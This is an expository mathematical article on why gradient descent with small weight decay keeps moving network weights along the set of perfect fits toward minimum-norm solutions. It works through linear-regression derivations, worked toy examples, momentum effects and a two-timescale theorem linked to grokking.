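# How gradient descent moves toward minimum-norm solutions after a neural network reaches zero training loss

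## Why parameters can keep moving after the training loss reaches zero

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training searches for parameter values that make the function reproduce a set of examples. Modern networks often have far more parameters than this requires, so many different settings of the parameters reproduce every example perfectly but can produce very different outputs for other inputs.

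The parameters can keep changing long after the network first fits the training data perfectly. During this time the training error stays practically zero, while predictions on new inputs can get better or worse. One account attributes this movement to weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight gently toward zero. In this account, the parameters move along the set of perfect fits, reducing their norm ‖w‖ as fast as possible without spoiling the fit, until they reach the perfect fit with the smallest norm. The norm is the Euclidean length of the vector w that lists all the parameters.

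### Counting the perfect fits

Suppose the network has d parameters and gives the output f(w, x) on an input x. The training data consist of k examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, and each output has m components. The training loss measures the total error:

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ ‖f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

It equals zero exactly when the network gets every example right. Gradient descent lowers it step by step: from a random start it repeatedly replaces w by w − η∇L(w), where the gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of slopes of the loss in each parameter and η is the step size, or learning rate. Much of the theory works instead with gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters follow the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(w). Theorists often prefer it, as Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, because it is easier to analyse.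 The price is that any effect of the step size disappears. (The usual loss for classification is a different case. It only approaches zero as the weights grow without limit, so no finite w brings it to zero.)

A perfect fit must satisfy km equations, one for each component of each output, in d unknowns. When d exceeds km, the network is overparameterised, and we expect d − km dimensions of freedom to remain, just as one linear equation in two unknowns leaves a line. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that this count is correct for networks built from smooth functions if the set of perfect fits, or zero-loss set, is not empty. The result holds "generically", meaning that it may require an arbitrarily small change to the data. Cooper also constructed a perfect fit for networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples,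 so their zero-loss set is not empty.

The word "generically" is needed because some labels produce a zero-loss set that isn't smooth. For example, suppose the network is f = w₁w₂x and the only training example is x = 1, y = 0. The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 0, which is the two coordinate axes, and the set isn't smooth at the origin, where they cross. If the label is 0.001 instead, the zero-loss set is a hyperbola, whose two branches are smooth. Cooper's proof uses the same idea of changing the labels for general networks. It relies on Sard's theorem, a result in differential topology which implies that the labels producing such crossings are a negligible fraction of all possible labels. Where the zero-loss set is smooth, it forms a curved surface called the zero-loss manifold.

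The freedom can be large even in a toy problem. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, fit ten points with a network that has one input, one output and 100 hidden units, each with three parameters. Ten equations in 300 unknowns leave 290 dimensions. (The units in that network have a kink, so the count applies only away from the kinks.)

### Directions that leave the training predictions alone

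We can study how the parameters move within the zero-loss set using the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every training output with respect to every parameter. It has one row for each of the km training outputs and one column for each of the d parameters. Changing the parameters from w to w + εv changes the training predictions by εJv, plus terms of order ε². A tangent direction is a v for which Jv = 0, so a small step along it leaves every training prediction unchanged to first order. If the rows of J are linearly independent, there are exactly d − km linearly independent tangent directions.

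The loss is flat to second order along the tangent directions. Its Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives of L, is the sum of JᵀJ and a second term that multiplies each training error by the curvature of the corresponding output. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, bound that second term by the square root of the loss, up to a constant, so it is zero at a perfect fit. There H = JᵀJ, so vᵀHv = ‖Jv‖², which is zero exactly when v is a tangent direction. The tangent directions therefore form the null space of the Hessian, and the loss curves upward in all other directions.

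*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives an example with two weights. The model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained to add using only the example 1 + 1 = 2, so the perfect fits form the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Here J is the row (1, 1), and the only tangent direction, up to scaling, is (1, −1), along which one weight grows by as much as the other shrinks. The weights start at (−1, 1). The gradient always points along (1, 1), so they move straight to the line, reaching it at (0, 2). At that point the model gets 1 + 1 right but computes 3 + 5 as 10. With weight decay, the weights then move slowly along the line to about (1, 1), the solution that adds any two numbers correctly. The training loss became very low within about ten steps, while the test loss took a few hundred.

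*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) divides tangent directions into those that change the network's output on some unseen inputs and those that change it on none. In Musat's model, moving along (1, −1) changes the answer for every pair of unequal numbers. In the network f = w₁w₂x, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ changes no predictions. Weight decay still brings the two weights closer in size, which lowers the norm without changing the function.

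### What can move the parameters along the set

Plain gradient flow cannot produce the creep in Musat's example. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀ times the vector of training errors, so when every error is zero, the gradient is zero and the parameters stop moving. The same is true of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a few random examples, because each example's contribution to the gradient is also zero. Damian and colleagues note that ordinary mini-batch SGD stays at any perfect fit where it starts, even one that generalizes poorly. The movement must have another source, and there are three main candidates.

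Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, which becomes L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ a small positive number. Gradient flow then follows dw/dt = −∇L(w) − λw. On the zero-loss set ∇L(w) is zero, so only the decay term −λw remains. At the point (0, 2) in Musat's example, this term is (0, −2λ), the sum of −λ(1, 1), which points off the zero-loss line, and λ(1, −1), which points along it. The loss rises steeply off the line, so its gradient cancels the first part after the weights move a tiny distance. Nothing cancels the second part, so the weights keep moving along the line. They stop at (1, 1), where the decay term is −λ(1, 1) and has no part along the line.

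The motion is slow because its speed is proportional to λ. In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues use λ = 0.001 and η = 0.01. At those values, weight decay alone takes about 1/(ηλ) = 100,000 steps to shrink a weight by a factor of 2.7. They prove in their main theorem that as λ tends to zero, training splits into a fast phase that ends on the set and a slow phase that moves along it.

Gradient noise can also keep parameters moving if it persists at a perfect fit, as it does when training adds fresh random errors to the labels at every step. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) shows how the resulting jitter across the zero-loss set adds up to a steady drift along it. A finite step size can cause drift even without noise. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) analyses variants of gradient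 descent that drift along the set as they repeatedly overshoot it, landing on alternate sides. In both analyses the drift lowers the sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves upward around a solution. Sharpness is different from the norm, so movement after zero loss is not by itself evidence that the norm is decreasing.

The implicit bias of a training procedure is its preference for some perfect fits over others, beyond what the training loss specifies. The idea that this preference involves the norm goes back at least to *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), which suggested that implicit norm regularisation, more than network size, might keep networks from overfitting. Vardi contrasts implicit bias with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on the norm, and *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) also counts weight decay as explicit. The terms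 are awkward, though, because *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a late-phase implicit bias that small weight decay induces.

Both usages are defensible. The formula states the penalty explicitly, and for tiny λ the minimum of the penalised loss lies close to the smallest perfect fit. But gradient descent need not find that minimum, and the formula doesn't specify which perfect fit the parameters will reach or what route they will take. Even the size of λ is a poor guide to where they end up. With λ = 0, the weights in Musat's example stay at (0, 2) forever, while any positive λ, however small, eventually moves them away.

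### Grokking

Interest in this slow movement grew sharply after Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that a network can start to do well on new data long after it has fit its training data. They gave small transformers (the type of network behind language models), with about 400,000 parameters, part of the table of an arithmetic operation and had them fill in the rest. One operation was division modulo 97, or division on the remainders 0 to 96. Trained on half of this table, the network got nearly all the training entries right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy came close to perfect only near a million. The paper calls this delayed jump grokking.

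Power and colleagues found evidence both for and against weight decay as the cause of grokking. When they compared training methods on the composition of permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, relative to most of the alternatives. But the network also grokked in their famous division run, where they left out weight decay to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They also found that pulling the weights toward their initial values, instead of toward zero, helped nearly as much as weight decay, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that small weights fully explain grokking. Grokking shows that something in the network keeps changing long after it fits the training examples, but it is still unclear whether weight decay drives the change and whether the norm is the right quantity to track.

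### Four claims

The norm-minimisation account combines four claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for another.

1. The norm falls after the training loss has reached zero.
2. The path is steepest descent on the norm within the zero-loss set: at every moment the parameters move in the tangent direction that lowers the norm fastest. The technical name is Riemannian gradient flow, which takes the ordinary gradient and removes every component that leaves the surface.
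3. The end point is the minimum-norm solution, the point of the zero-loss set with the smallest norm.
4. A lower norm brings better predictions on new inputs.

Gradient flow with weight decay descends L + (λ/2)‖w‖², so this quantity never increases. Once the training loss L has fallen to ε, the squared norm can rise by at most 2ε/λ from then on. When ε is tiny compared with λ, the norm has almost no room to grow, so a plot showing it fall gives little evidence about the mechanism.

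Musat stresses that steepest descent is a much stronger claim than a decrease in the norm. The two-weight example cannot test it, because its perfect fits form a line, along which there is only one way to lower the norm. Fitting three weights to the single fact 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 gives a plane of perfect fits, where many indirect routes also lead to (1, 1, 1). In four runs from different starting points, Musat's weights first reached the plane and then went directly to that point.

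Even a path of steepest descent can miss the minimum-norm solution if the zero-loss set is curved. For example, with two parameters and the loss (w₂ − w₁² + 1)², the perfect fits form the parabola w₂ = w₁² − 1. Two points on it, one on each side of the vertical axis, are equally close to the origin. If the parabola shifts slightly sideways, one of those points becomes closer than the other. Parameters that start on the outer side of the more distant point move to it and stay there, because every small move along the curve from that point raises the norm. Accordingly, Boursier and colleagues prove a weaker result than the third claim. They show that the limit is a stationary point of the constrained problem, where no tangent direction lowers the norm to first order.

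Whether a smaller norm helps on new inputs depends on the task. The training example 1 + 1 = 2 also fits the rule "double the second number". If that were the true rule, the weights (0, 2) would be correct, and weight decay would move the network away from them. Boursier and colleagues state that their theorem does not by itself imply any improvement in test loss. Lyu and colleagues built a classification problem in which the network first reaches perfect accuracy on both training and test data, but much later its test accuracy collapses as the bias from weight decay takes over. They named this "misgrokking".

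## Linear models, where the movement can be solved exactly

In linear regression, a few lines of algebra are enough to check the first three claims. The model's output is wᵀx, a weighted sum of the entries of x. These entries may be complicated functions of some raw data, as long as the functions stay fixed during training. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the k training inputs, and y the vector of their targets. The loss is L(w) = ½‖Xw − y‖², and the Jacobian is X for every w. If there are more weights than examples and no training input is a linear combination of the others, the perfect fits form a plane of dimension d − k. Its tangent directions are the same at every point and make up the null space of X, the set of vectors perpendicular to all the training inputs.

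### Without weight decay, the end point depends on the start

The gradient Xᵀ(Xw − y) is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient flow can only add multiples of those inputs to the weights. Split the initial weights w₀ into two perpendicular parts, a combination of the training inputs and a part in the null space. Gradient flow changes the first part until the fit is perfect and never changes the second. It ends at

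w∞ = w₀ + X†(y − Xw₀), where X† = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

X† is the pseudoinverse of X. The point w∞ is the projection of w₀ onto the solution plane, so it is the perfect fit closest to the starting point w₀. The displacement w∞ − w₀ is a linear combination of training inputs and is therefore perpendicular to the plane. By the Pythagorean theorem, every other perfect fit is farther from w₀.

The minimum-norm solution X†y is the perfect fit closest to the origin, which is generally a different point. If P is the matrix that projects onto the null space, then

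‖w∞‖² = ‖X†y‖² + ‖Pw₀‖².

Gradient flow without weight decay therefore finds the minimum-norm solution only if w₀ has no null-space component, as when w₀ = 0. From any other start, only the displacement w∞ − w₀ has the smallest possible norm. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) derives the formula for w∞ but incorrectly calls w∞ the minimum-norm fit for any start.

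This is why plain gradient flow stops at (0, 2) in Musat's two-weight example. The starting point (−1, 1) is perpendicular to the only training input, (1, 1), so it lies entirely in the null space. If it started from (0, 0), gradient flow would stop at the minimum-norm solution.

Random initial weights almost always have a null-space part, usually a large one. If the weights are independent Gaussians with variance ν², the expected squared length of that part is (d − k)ν². With 1,000 weights, 100 examples and ν = 1, the initial squared length is about 1,000, and training leaves about 900 of it unchanged. A new input usually has some component perpendicular to every training input, and the model still applies its random initial weights to that component.

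### Weight decay removes what is left of the start

With weight decay, the weights follow dw/dt = −Xᵀ(Xw − y) − λw. The first term has no component in the null space of X, so only weight decay acts on the part of the weights in that space, which shrinks as exp(−λt) whatever the data.

The rest of the weights move faster. Each singular value σ of X measures how strongly X stretches one particular direction, and the weights approach their limit along that direction at the rate σ² + λ. Litman and Guo solve these equations for a start at zero and show that the limit is the solution of ridge regression, the standard name for least squares with a squared-norm penalty:

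w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

As λ tends to zero, this tends to the minimum-norm solution X†y.

When λ is much smaller than the smallest σ², the two phases separate cleanly. After the fast phase, and up to an error proportional to λ, the weights are

w(t) ≈ X†y + exp(−λt) Pw₀.

This is a straight line from the projection of the start to the minimum-norm solution, and it is also the path of steepest descent on the norm. The gradient of ½‖w‖² is w, and removing the component that leaves the plane gives Pw, so steepest descent moves the weights along −Pw, exactly as weight decay does. The squared norm has a single minimum on the plane, so the weights can't get stuck anywhere else. The first three claims therefore hold for linear regression in the limit of small λ. On a curved zero-loss set, the tangent directions turn as the weights move, so this formula no longer applies.

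### Learning addition from one example

Musat's example is small enough to solve completely. The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², the start is (−1, 1), and we take λ = 0.01. Let s = w₁ + w₂ be the sum of the weights and δ = w₂ − w₁ their difference. The loss pushes both weights equally, so its effect doubles in the sum and cancels in the difference:

ds/dt = −4(s − 2) − λs

dδ/dt = −λδ

Since s starts at 0 and δ at 2, the solutions are

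s(t) = (8/(4 + λ)) · (1 − exp(−(4 + λ)t))

δ(t) = 2 exp(−λt)

The sum of the weights settles with a time constant of about 0.25, and their difference with a time constant of 100. By t = 2 the weights are at about (0.02, 1.98), and they then move along the line toward (1, 1) over hundreds of time units.

Suppose the true rule is x₁ + x₂ and the test inputs are independent standard normals. The mean squared test error is then (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)², which equals ((s − 2)² + δ²)/2. It starts at 4, drops to about 2 in the fast phase, and then follows 2 exp(−2λt). The training loss falls below 0.02 at t ≈ 0.7, but the test error does not fall below that level until t ≈ 230, about 340 times as long, when the weights are at (0.90, 1.10).

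Musat ran the example with penalties equivalent to λ = 0.02, 0.2 and 0.4, and saw that weaker decay gives a lower final training loss but later generalisation. The formulas show how strong the trade-off is:

| λ | Final value of each weight | Final training loss | Time until test error is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.00002 | 230 |
| 0.02 | 0.995 | 0.0001 | 115 |
| 0.2 | 0.952 | 0.009 | 12 |
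| 0.4 | 0.909 | 0.033 | 8 |

At λ = 0.4 there is hardly a separate slow phase, and the weights end visibly short of (1, 1).

The example also shows that a test plateau can depend on how performance is measured. The test error has no real plateau, since half of the error left after the fast phase is gone by t ≈ 35, but it looks flat on the logarithmic time axis that papers on grokking usually use. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) point out in *To Grok Grokking* that regression losses typically decay smoothly in this way, and that a plateau appears in their experiments when they instead count the share of test inputs with a small enough error. In Musat's example with λ = 0.01, the weights decay exponentially at a steady rate, but the share of test predictions within 0.1 of the right answer stays low for a long time and then rises fairly quickly. It is about 6% after the fast phase, 15% at t = 100,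 52% at t = 230 and 98% at t = 350.

### Bounds on the delay

Xu and colleagues prove that the same delay occurs in linear regression with many weights and many examples. A fixed "teacher" vector w\* generates the labels without noise, so the model can represent the true rule. The initial weights are independent Gaussians with variance ν². Gradient descent with step size η minimises half the average squared training error plus (λ/2)‖w‖².

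The theorem compares two times. Choose a small training tolerance ε and a test-error level c that is at least ε. Let t₁ be the last step at which the training loss is ε or more, and t₂ the first step at which the test error is c or less. With high probability,

t₁ ≤ k ln(6b²‖w₀‖²/ε) / (2ημ)

t₂ ≥ ln[ (d − k)ν² / (2(√(c/κ) + ‖w\*‖)²) ] / (4ηλ)

Here b is an upper limit on the length of any input vector, μ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX, and κ is the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ], the average of xxᵀ over all possible inputs. The bound on t₁ does not involve λ, while the bound on t₂ grows as 1/λ, so reducing λ can make the gap arbitrarily long.

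The proof of the second bound uses the fact that every step multiplies the null-space part of the weights by exactly 1 − ηλ. The test error is at least κ‖w − w\*‖². As long as the null-space part is much longer than w\*, the weights are far from w\*, so the test error stays high.

The leftover from the start has to be large for this to work. The proof requires (d − k)ν² to be at least eight times both ‖w\*‖² and c/κ. Because no input is longer than b, κ is at most b²/d, so ν² must exceed 8c/b². The theorem therefore doesn't cover a model that starts with very small weights. This is expected because such a model starts near the point where weight decay would eventually take it. The theorem also requires λ to be small compared with ε/‖w\*‖² and b√ε/‖w\*‖, a step size below 1/(λ + b²), and a number of examples of order b⁴‖w\*‖⁴/ε² or more.

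That last condition makes the model eventually generalise. The teacher fits every example, so the penalised loss at w\* is just (λ/2)‖w\*‖². The minimiser's penalised loss can't be higher, so its norm is at most ‖w\*‖. A standard statistical bound then implies that, with enough examples, a linear model with a limited norm and a small training error also has a small test error. So the fourth claim holds here too, but only because the true rule has a modest norm relative to the amount of data.

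For a general teacher, the theorem guarantees that the test error eventually falls below ε but gives no upper limit on t₂. When w\* = 0, Xu and colleagues also prove that ‖w‖² shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ, which matches the rate in their lower bound.

Their default experiment uses 100 examples, 1,000 weights, Gaussian inputs, ν = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and both tolerances at 0.01. With these settings, their formulas for Gaussian inputs give an upper bound of about 1,500 steps for t₁ and a lower bound of about 12,000 for t₂. In simulations, the measured times changed with the settings much as the bounds do. t₂ was proportional to 1/λ, using fewer examples shortened t₁, and a larger initial variance increased both times logarithmically. The number of weights made little difference.

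They found similar behaviour in two-layer networks. In one experiment they froze the first layer at random values, which makes the network linear in its remaining weights. In another they trained both layers on a target function that was zero everywhere. This second test is weaker than it sounds, because setting all the weights to zero solves the task.

Xu and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from specific training conditions and is not an inherent failure of deep learning. This is hard to dispute for linear models. As they note, training from zero without weight decay also ends at the minimum-norm solution. The slow phase therefore only removes the effect of the random initialization, and starting from zero would avoid that phase. Their theorem does not address whether the same is true of networks whose features change during training.

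Noisy labels are another open problem. The minimum-norm solution fits the noise along with the signal, and Xu and colleagues warn that, with their techniques, an arbitrarily small λ may then prevent generalisation entirely.

Even without weight decay, a linear regression model can reach a low training loss and improve on new data much later. Suppose the weights are off by an amount e along a direction with singular value σ. This adds ½σ²e² to the training loss, which is tiny when σ is small, but it may add much more to the test error. Gradient flow alone shrinks e at the rate σ², which is also tiny. Very small singular values are typical when the numbers of weights and examples are about equal. Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai studied grokking in this setting without weight decay, in earlier work that Xu and colleagues discuss and describe as non-rigorous. Boursier and colleagues wrote that, to the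 best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression tasks without weight decay. That is right for the null-space part of the weights, which stays frozen without it, but too strong for regression in general.

### Directions that matter only for new data

Kim uses two matrices to separate the null-space directions that change predictions on new inputs from those that change no predictions at all. One is the average of JₓᵀJₓ over the training inputs, where Jₓ is the Jacobian of the output at input x. The other is the same average over all inputs that could occur. For either matrix G, vᵀGv is the mean squared change in the predictions, to first order, when the weights move by v. If the training inputs are random draws from the same distribution as the new ones, then with probability one a direction that changes no prediction anywhere also changes none on the training set. The parameter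 space therefore splits into three perpendicular parts.

Kim tested the split in a synthetic linear model with 60 weights and 8 training examples, whose inputs vary in only 20 dimensions:

| Part of parameter space | Changes training predictions? | Changes predictions on new inputs? | Dimensions in Kim's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit directions | yes | yes | 8 |
| "Grokking subspace" | no | yes | 12 |
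| Population-null directions | no | no | 40 |

Weight decay shrinks the weights in the grokking subspace and in the population-null directions at exactly the same rate, but only shrinkage in the grokking subspace affects test error. In Kim's model, shrinkage in 40 of the 52 null-space dimensions lowers the norm without changing any prediction. The size of a drop in the norm is therefore a poor measure of how much generalisation will improve.

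Kim also derives the shape of the late test-error curve. After n steps, the difference between the test error and its final value is

Aρⁿ + Bρ²ⁿ + terms that vanish faster,

where ρ is a number slightly below 1, the factor by which each step shrinks the null-space part in the slow phase. B is never negative, but A can have either sign. It is zero if the final weights are already the best possible ones along the grokking subspace. If A is negative, the test error eventually approaches its final value from below, which means that late training makes predictions worse.

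Both cases occur in Musat's example if we change the true rule, even though the training data and the path of the weights stay the same. Let u = exp(−λt), which corresponds to ρⁿ, and ignore terms of order λ. If the rule is x₁ + x₂, the test error after the fast phase is 2u², so A = 0 and the error falls throughout. If the rule is 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, which also gives 2 for the training example, the error is 0.5 − 2u + 2u². At λ = 0.01, it falls from 0.5 to zero at t ≈ 69, when the weights pass through (0.5, 1.5), and then rises back to 0.5 as they continue to (1, 1).

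### Momentum and decoupled decay

Most training uses momentum, which adds to each update a fraction β of the previous one. In the standard form that Kim analyses, known as heavy-ball momentum, a velocity v and the weights change as follows:

v ← βv − η(∇L(w) + λw)

w ← w + v

In the null space the loss gradient is zero. If q is a null-space coordinate of the weights, its value after step n + 1 depends only on its two previous values:

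qₙ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)qₙ − βqₙ₋₁

The solution is a sum of two geometric sequences, whose ratios are the roots of ρ² − (1 + β − ηλ)ρ + β = 0. If ηλ is less than (1 − √β)², both roots are real, and the larger one sets the pace of the slow phase. For weak decay it is close to 1 − ηλ/(1 − β). The number of steps that the null-space part needs to shrink from an initial size to a target size is therefore about

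((1 − β)/(ηλ)) · ln(initial/target).

Without momentum the factor is 1/(ηλ), so momentum of β = 0.9 makes the slow phase ten times as fast. The speedup occurs because a steady push accumulates in the velocity. Each push contributes its full size to the current step, β times its size to the next, β² times to the one after, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − β) times its size.

The speed-up disappears with decoupled weight decay, in which the optimiser computes v from the loss gradient alone and then subtracts ηλw directly from the weights. Once the initial velocity has died out, each step multiplies the null-space part by 1 − ηλ, so the slow phase takes 1/(1 − β) times as many steps as with the ordinary penalty. At β = 0.95, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.002, the rates in Kim's simulation imply that the null-space part halves about every 330 steps with the ordinary penalty and about every 6,900 steps with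 decoupled decay. Two experiments with the same λ can therefore have very different delays. Kim's formulas do not cover accelerated momentum or adaptive optimisers.

Kim measured the step count in the synthetic model for 36 combinations of λ, η and β. The counts were within 2.2% of the exact formula, with no fitted constants. In another test, Kim paused training after the model had fit its examples, rescaled the part of the weights and velocity in the grokking subspace, and resumed. The training predictions did not change, but each tenfold increase in that part added about 1,100 steps to the time it took to shrink to the target size, as the formula predicts. These experiments confirm the algebra and the code, but they can't show whether neural networks behave like linear models.

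### A first check in a network

To test that, Kim trained a two-layer network with 6,528 weights on addition modulo 17. The training set contained 158 of the 289 possible pairs of numbers, and the weights started at five times their usual size. In the main run, the network got every training pair right after about 400 steps but did not reach 90% accuracy on the other pairs until about step 10,500.

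Kim then varied η, λ and β over 27 combinations, always with the same initial weights and training pairs. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy in the allotted time, the number of steps needed was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). The slope on a log-log plot was 1.01, and exact proportionality would give 1.

This is good evidence that weight decay sets the speed of the slow phase in this network, though it comes from one architecture and one random seed. We can infer little from it about the direction of the movement, because any path that weight decay alone drives along the zero-loss set would slow down in the same proportion, whether or not it was the path of steepest descent.

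The linear model matches the experiment less well in detail. Late in the main run, the test loss approached its final level at a rate of 0.00045 per step, against a predicted 0.0006. Kim also computed the directions of the grokking subspace at step 2,000, after the network had fit the training pairs but before it generalised, and found that the part of the weights along those fixed directions shrank several times more slowly than the test loss. Kim attributes the gap to the Jacobian, which is constant in a linear model but rotated during grokking, so the directions that left the training predictions unchanged at step 2,000 no longer did so later.

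## The general theorem for training with small weight decay

For a neural network, whose tangent directions turn as the weights move, there is usually no formula for the path like the one for linear models. The theorem that Boursier and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference nevertheless describes both phases of training in the limit of small λ. It covers a large class of smooth loss functions F(w), of which the squared error L is one example. The weights start at a point w₀ that does not depend on λ, and they follow gradient flow with weight decay:

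dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

### Two time scales

Over any fixed stretch of training, a small enough λ makes almost no difference. Let w⁰(t) be the unregularised path, which starts at the same point but has no weight decay. Suppose both paths stay in a region where no weight vector is longer than R, and where the gradients of F at two points differ by at most c times the distance between them. Weight decay pushes the paths apart at a speed of at most λR, and the loss can amplify an existing gap at a rate of at most c. Together these give

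‖w(t) − w⁰(t)‖ ≤ λ t exp(ct) R.

For any fixed t, the right-hand side tends to zero as λ does. But it also grows exponentially with t, so it is not a useful bound for very long training, during which the two paths separate.

To see what happens then, we can measure time in units of 1/λ. In the rescaled time τ = λt, the equation becomes

dw/dτ = −w − (1/λ)∇F(w).

Weight decay now has ordinary strength, while the loss pulls with a force that grows without limit as λ shrinks. We would expect this force to hold the weights on the set of minima and to cancel whatever part of the decay points off it. The theorem confirms this. For every τ > 0, the weights tend to the solution of

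dw/dτ = −P(w)w,

which starts at the end point of the unregularised path. Here P(w) is the matrix that projects onto the null space of the Hessian of F at w. That null space consists of the tangent directions, so this is Riemannian gradient flow on ½‖w‖². Along it, ‖w‖² falls at the rate 2‖P(w)w‖² per unit of τ until w has no tangent part left.

### A network with two weights

The network f = w₁w₂x goes through both phases and is simple enough to solve. Suppose the only training example is x = 1, y = 1, so the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² and the perfect fits form the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. Write e = w₁w₂ − 1 for the training error. Then

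dw₁/dt = −e w₂ − λw₁

dw₂/dt = −e w₁ − λw₂

The loss contributes −2e w₁w₂ + 2e w₁w₂ = 0 to the rate of change of D = w₁² − w₂², and weight decay contributes −2λD. So D(t) = D(0) exp(−2λt) exactly, for any λ.

Without weight decay, D never changes. If the weights start at (2, 0), then D = 4, and gradient flow must stop at the point of the hyperbola where w₁² − w₂² = 4, which is about (2.06, 0.49). With λ = 0.001, the weights reach almost the same point within a few units of time. They then slide along the hyperbola as D decays, passing (1.41, 0.71) at t = 500, (1.14, 0.87) at t = 1,000 and (1.02, 0.98) at t = 2,000. The squared norm drops from 4.47 to about 2. On this hyperbola, the equation dw/dτ = −P(w)w gives the same decay, dD/dτ = −2D.

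*Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network* (2025) studies the same norm-reducing flow for products of many weight matrices.

### Why the loss drops out of the slow motion

In the two-weight network, D determines where on the hyperbola the weights would end up if we switched weight decay off. Boursier and colleagues use a general version of this idea, a map Φ for which Φ(w) is the point where unregularised gradient flow from w ends. The slow phase begins at Φ(w₀). If w is in the set of minima, Φ(w) = w because the flow doesn't move.

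Moving w a little way along −∇F(w) leaves it on the same unregularised path, so the end point stays the same. If DΦ(w) is the matrix of derivatives of Φ, this means that

DΦ(w)∇F(w) = 0.

We can now follow Φ(w) instead of w. By the chain rule,

dΦ(w)/dτ = −DΦ(w)[w + (1/λ)∇F(w)] = −DΦ(w)w.

The term with the factor 1/λ, which made the equation hard to control, has vanished everywhere near the set of minima, not only on the set itself.

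It remains to show that DΦ equals P on the set and that w stays close to Φ(w).

For the first of these, let w be a point on the set and v a tangent direction. A small step along v stays on the set up to second order, and Φ fixes every point of the set, so DΦ(w)v = v. For the other directions, differentiating the identity DΦ·∇F = 0 gives two terms. One contains ∇F(w), which is zero on the set, so the other, DΦ(w)H, must also be zero, where H is the Hessian. DΦ(w) therefore sends every vector of the form Hv to zero, and since H is symmetric, these are exactly the vectors perpendicular to its null space. The null space consists of the tangent directions, which DΦ(w) keeps fixed, so DΦ(w) is the orthogonal projection P(w) onto it. Li, Wang and Arora had proved this for their analysis of noisy training.

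The weights stay close to the set of minimisers because gradient flow never increases the penalised loss F(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². Once F is close to its minimum, it can rise by only an amount proportional to λ, and near the set, weights with a small loss are a small distance from it. So w and Φ(w) are nearly the same point, and the equation for Φ(w) becomes dw/dτ = −P(w)w with small errors. Over any fixed interval of τ, the effect of those errors tends to zero as λ does.

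Boursier and colleagues join the two halves of the proof at the time t = ln(1/λ)/(2c). As λ → 0, this time tends to infinity, so the unregularised path has time to reach Φ(w₀), while the bound on the gap between the regularised and unregularised paths, √λ ln(1/λ)R/(2c), tends to zero. They describe a time of this order as necessary, but it is necessary only because of the bound. At t = 1/√λ, for example, the weights are also close to Φ(w₀), since only √λ units of rescaled time have passed.

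### Why the order of the limits matters

"Train for a long time with very small weight decay" can mean two different things. The null-space part of a linear model shows the difference most simply, since it shrinks as exp(−λt). If λ tends to zero at a fixed t, this factor tends to 1 and the part stays as it was. If t tends to infinity at a fixed λ, the factor tends to 0, however small λ is. The same thing happens in the general theorem:

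| Training time t | Where the weights are as λ → 0 |
|---|---|
| fixed | on the unregularised path, at time t |
| growing, but much more slowly than 1/λ | Φ(w₀), the end of the unregularised path |
| τ/λ, with τ fixed | on the slow flow, at time τ |
| infinite for each λ | at a stationary point of the norm on the set of minima |

Boursier and colleagues identify grokking with the cases where the two orders give different end points. In the limit, the whole fast phase takes place at τ = 0, so the limiting path jumps there from w₀ to Φ(w₀), and the convergence is uniform only on intervals of τ that exclude zero.

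The theorem implies that the weights approach the slow flow as λ shrinks, but it gives no rate, so we can't use it to determine whether λ = 0.001 is small enough for a particular network.

### What the theorem assumes

F must have three continuous derivatives, and the third must not change too abruptly. This excludes networks with kinked activation functions, although Boursier and colleagues also ran an experiment on one. F must also be "tame", which rules out functions that oscillate infinitely often. Polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and their finite combinations qualify. Tameness is needed because a bounded gradient flow on a function that isn't tame can circle forever without settling, and then Φ(w₀) would not exist.

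The unregularised path must stay bounded, which rules out classification problems in which the network can separate the classes perfectly.

The most restrictive assumption is that the connected set of stationary points containing Φ(w₀) is a smooth manifold of local minima, and that the loss curves upward in every direction perpendicular to it, with a curvature of at least some fixed μ > 0. In linear regression, μ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX. In the two-weight network above, the curvature perpendicular to the hyperbola is w₁² + w₂², which is at least 2 on the hyperbola, so μ = 2. This curvature pulls the weights back when weight decay pushes them off the manifold. If it could be arbitrarily close to zero, no λ would be small enough to separate the two phases.

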